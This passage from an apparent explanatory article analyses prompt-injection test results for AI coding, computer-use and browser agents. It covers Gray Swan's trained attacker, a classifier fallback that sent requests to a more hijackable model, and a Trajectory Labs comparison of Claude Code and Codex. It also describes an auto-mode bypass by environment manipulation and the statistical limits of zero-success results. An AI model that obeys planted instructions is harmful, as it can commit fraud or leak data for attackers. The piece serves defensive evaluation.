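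The comparison between companies is biased in both directions. Gray Swan tested Claude without its probes, while the other companies' public services may have included safeguards, which would favour those companies. But models that were targets in the original contests tend to do worse, because people wrote attacks specifically for them. Anthropic warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not comparable for this reason, and in September it left out all such models.

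The benchmark also uses a fixed list of attack texts that worked on several models, so it does not measure resistance to an attacker who concentrates on one model. Even so, the gap between 1.0% and 24% is probably too wide to come from test design alone.

### A stronger attacker in coding

The September card also shows what happened when Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results for Opus 5 with reasoning on, always in the same 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each:

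| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| September, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 27 | 0.39% | 11 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 | 18.21% | 40 |

The first increase probably came from the new fallback rule, since the older Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. The second came from stronger attacks. Probes still stopped most of them, but with 200 attempts the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario.

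Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a forecast. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and they risk being discovered if they try hundreds of times. This argument is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for a coding product, because anyone can install a copy and practise on it.

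The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but every success came from a response by Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests under the fallback rule. That implies a success rate of roughly 89% against Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The cybersecurity classifier is meant to stop people from using a powerful model for hacking, but here it increased the risk of hijacking by passing requests with planted instructions to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Fable 5.1's attack success rate of zero may also understate its vulnerability, because the classifier didn't divert requests at random and may have left Fable 5.1 with the weaker attacks.

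A mistake in the test settings also distorted some earlier results. Gray Swan found that runs labelled as having no reasoning had used it on the newest Claude models. In the corrected computer-use test, 3.57% of attack attempts on Opus 5 without reasoning succeeded, compared with 0.39% in July. The new fallback rule may account for some of the difference.

### Browser agents

During 2026, the success rate of browser attacks on Claude without safeguards fell from 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 to 3.70% on Opus 5. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

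The September test used 110 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. They succeeded once against the earlier Fable 5 with auto mode on, after Opus 4.8 had taken over the session.

More capable models weren't always more resistant to attack. In July, 29.7% of browser attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards, compared with 0.93% on the smaller Sonnet 5. But Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attack success rate within 15 tries was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5.

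People had developed these browser attacks against Opus 4.7. An attack that fooled Opus 4.7 may fail against Opus 5 because the newer model is better at resisting planted instructions in general, or only because it has learned to recognise that style of attack. The coding results are a reason for caution, since Opus 5 looked nearly as strong there until Gray Swan improved the attacker. Neither card includes a browser test with an attacker trained on Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

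### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, and published the results in August 2026 alongside its study of human approval. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them hidden from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times on the product versions available on July 17. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the loss of private data.

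| Agent | Permission setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto-review is the OpenAI reviewer described earlier, and Full Access runs Codex without it. The reviewer prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test shows much less about auto mode, because nearly every attack on Claude failed even without it. If the 0.09% success rate without auto mode covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

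Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7. This could have made the test harder for Claude, because attacks often work best on models similar to the one they were written for. It could also have made the test easier, if Anthropic had trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the comparison, and the 5.83% figure for Codex may be out of date.

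### What zero successes can prove

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose an attacker makes n independent attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with this, at the usual 95% level, is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%. If the true rate were any higher, 720 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

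But the 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If a model resists an attack once, it will probably resist the same attack the next nine times, so the repeats add little information. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be about 4%, ten times as high.

The right figure for the Trajectory Labs test is between these limits, depending on how much results varied between runs of the same scenario. Using three Claude models doesn't triple the evidence either, because all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

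The other zeros look less impressive when the scenario is the unit:

| Result | Limit if all attempts are independent | Limit if scenarios are the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, 0 of 720 attempts in 72 scenarios | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Opus 5 in the browser, 0 of 1,290 attempts in 129 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fable 5.1 in the browser, 0 of 1,100 attempts in 110 scenarios | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The 2,826 failed attacks on Fable 5.1 in coding came from at most 40 scenarios, so the upper limit on its attack success rate there could be as low as 0.1% or higher than 7%.

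All these limits assume that the scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks an agent will meet, which no test can guarantee. Success rates depend, for example, on the attacker's goal. Gong and colleagues tested seven models on language tasks and found that attacks aiming for a subtly wrong answer succeeded more often than attacks with conventional goals on every model, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. The models also ranked differently depending on whether the attacker wanted a wrong answer or a harmful one. The model with the lowest published rate for data theft may therefore not be the hardest to mislead about a price or a date.

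In August, an outside researcher got past auto mode with an attack that Willison classifies as environment manipulation rather than classic prompt injection.

### What the companies leave out

In spring 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection and found that no two had measured the same thing:

| Company | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
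| Anthropic, for Opus 4.8 | Rates for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, with the effect of repeated tries | How often the probes flag harmless text |
| OpenAI, for GPT-5.5 | One score for connectors, which link the model to outside services, using known attacks | Rates for other settings, repeated tries or adaptive attackers |
| Google, for Gemini 3 | A statement that resistance had improved | Any success rate |
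| Meta | Rates for its guardrail software on AgentDojo | Rates for a model in a real product |

OpenAI's score was 0.963 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI didn't present the lower score as a decline. The 3.7% isn't comparable with Opus 4.8's 31.5% in the browser, because OpenAI used attacks it already knew about on one kind of task, while Anthropic hired people to find new ones. On Gray Swan's benchmark, where both models faced the same attacks, GPT-5.5 did much worse than Opus 4.8, with an attack success rate of 20.8% within 15 tries compared with 5.5%.

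In Meta's tests, combining the Prompt Guard 2 filter with AlignmentCheck cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Tests by Choi and colleagues showed that these two defences do little against forged data. A fixed benchmark like AgentDojo may also overstate how well they handle planted instructions.

The companies have published some evidence outside their system cards. Google DeepMind described attacks on an earlier Gemini model in its 2025 paper, and OpenAI has reported how often Codex's reviewer refuses synthetic attacks. But a buyer can't easily combine these results with those in the system cards, because they cover different models and count different things.

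Anthropic's disclosures are the most detailed, but gaps in its tables limit their usefulness. Anthropic accepted a slightly higher attack success rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards than for Opus 4.7 to reduce false alarms, but the tables don't show how many it avoided. The July and September browser results combine the probes with auto mode's check on actions, so they don't show how much each contributed. The tests cover planted instructions but not the false diagnoses and forged records that caused serious problems in other studies.

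Anthropic has released several models since Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026), published on September 22, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and its system card also covers prompt injection, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

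Even a current rate may not apply to a buyer's own agent. VentureBeat pointed out in the spring that Opus 4.8's 0.5% browser rate was for Anthropic's own products with all their safeguards, which developers using the model through Anthropic's API didn't get. A web shop that built its own agent on Opus 4.8 would have started much closer to the 31.5%, and its rate would also have depended on its prompts, tools and permissions. VentureBeat therefore advises companies to treat any setting without a published rate as untested, and to attack their own agents before deploying them.
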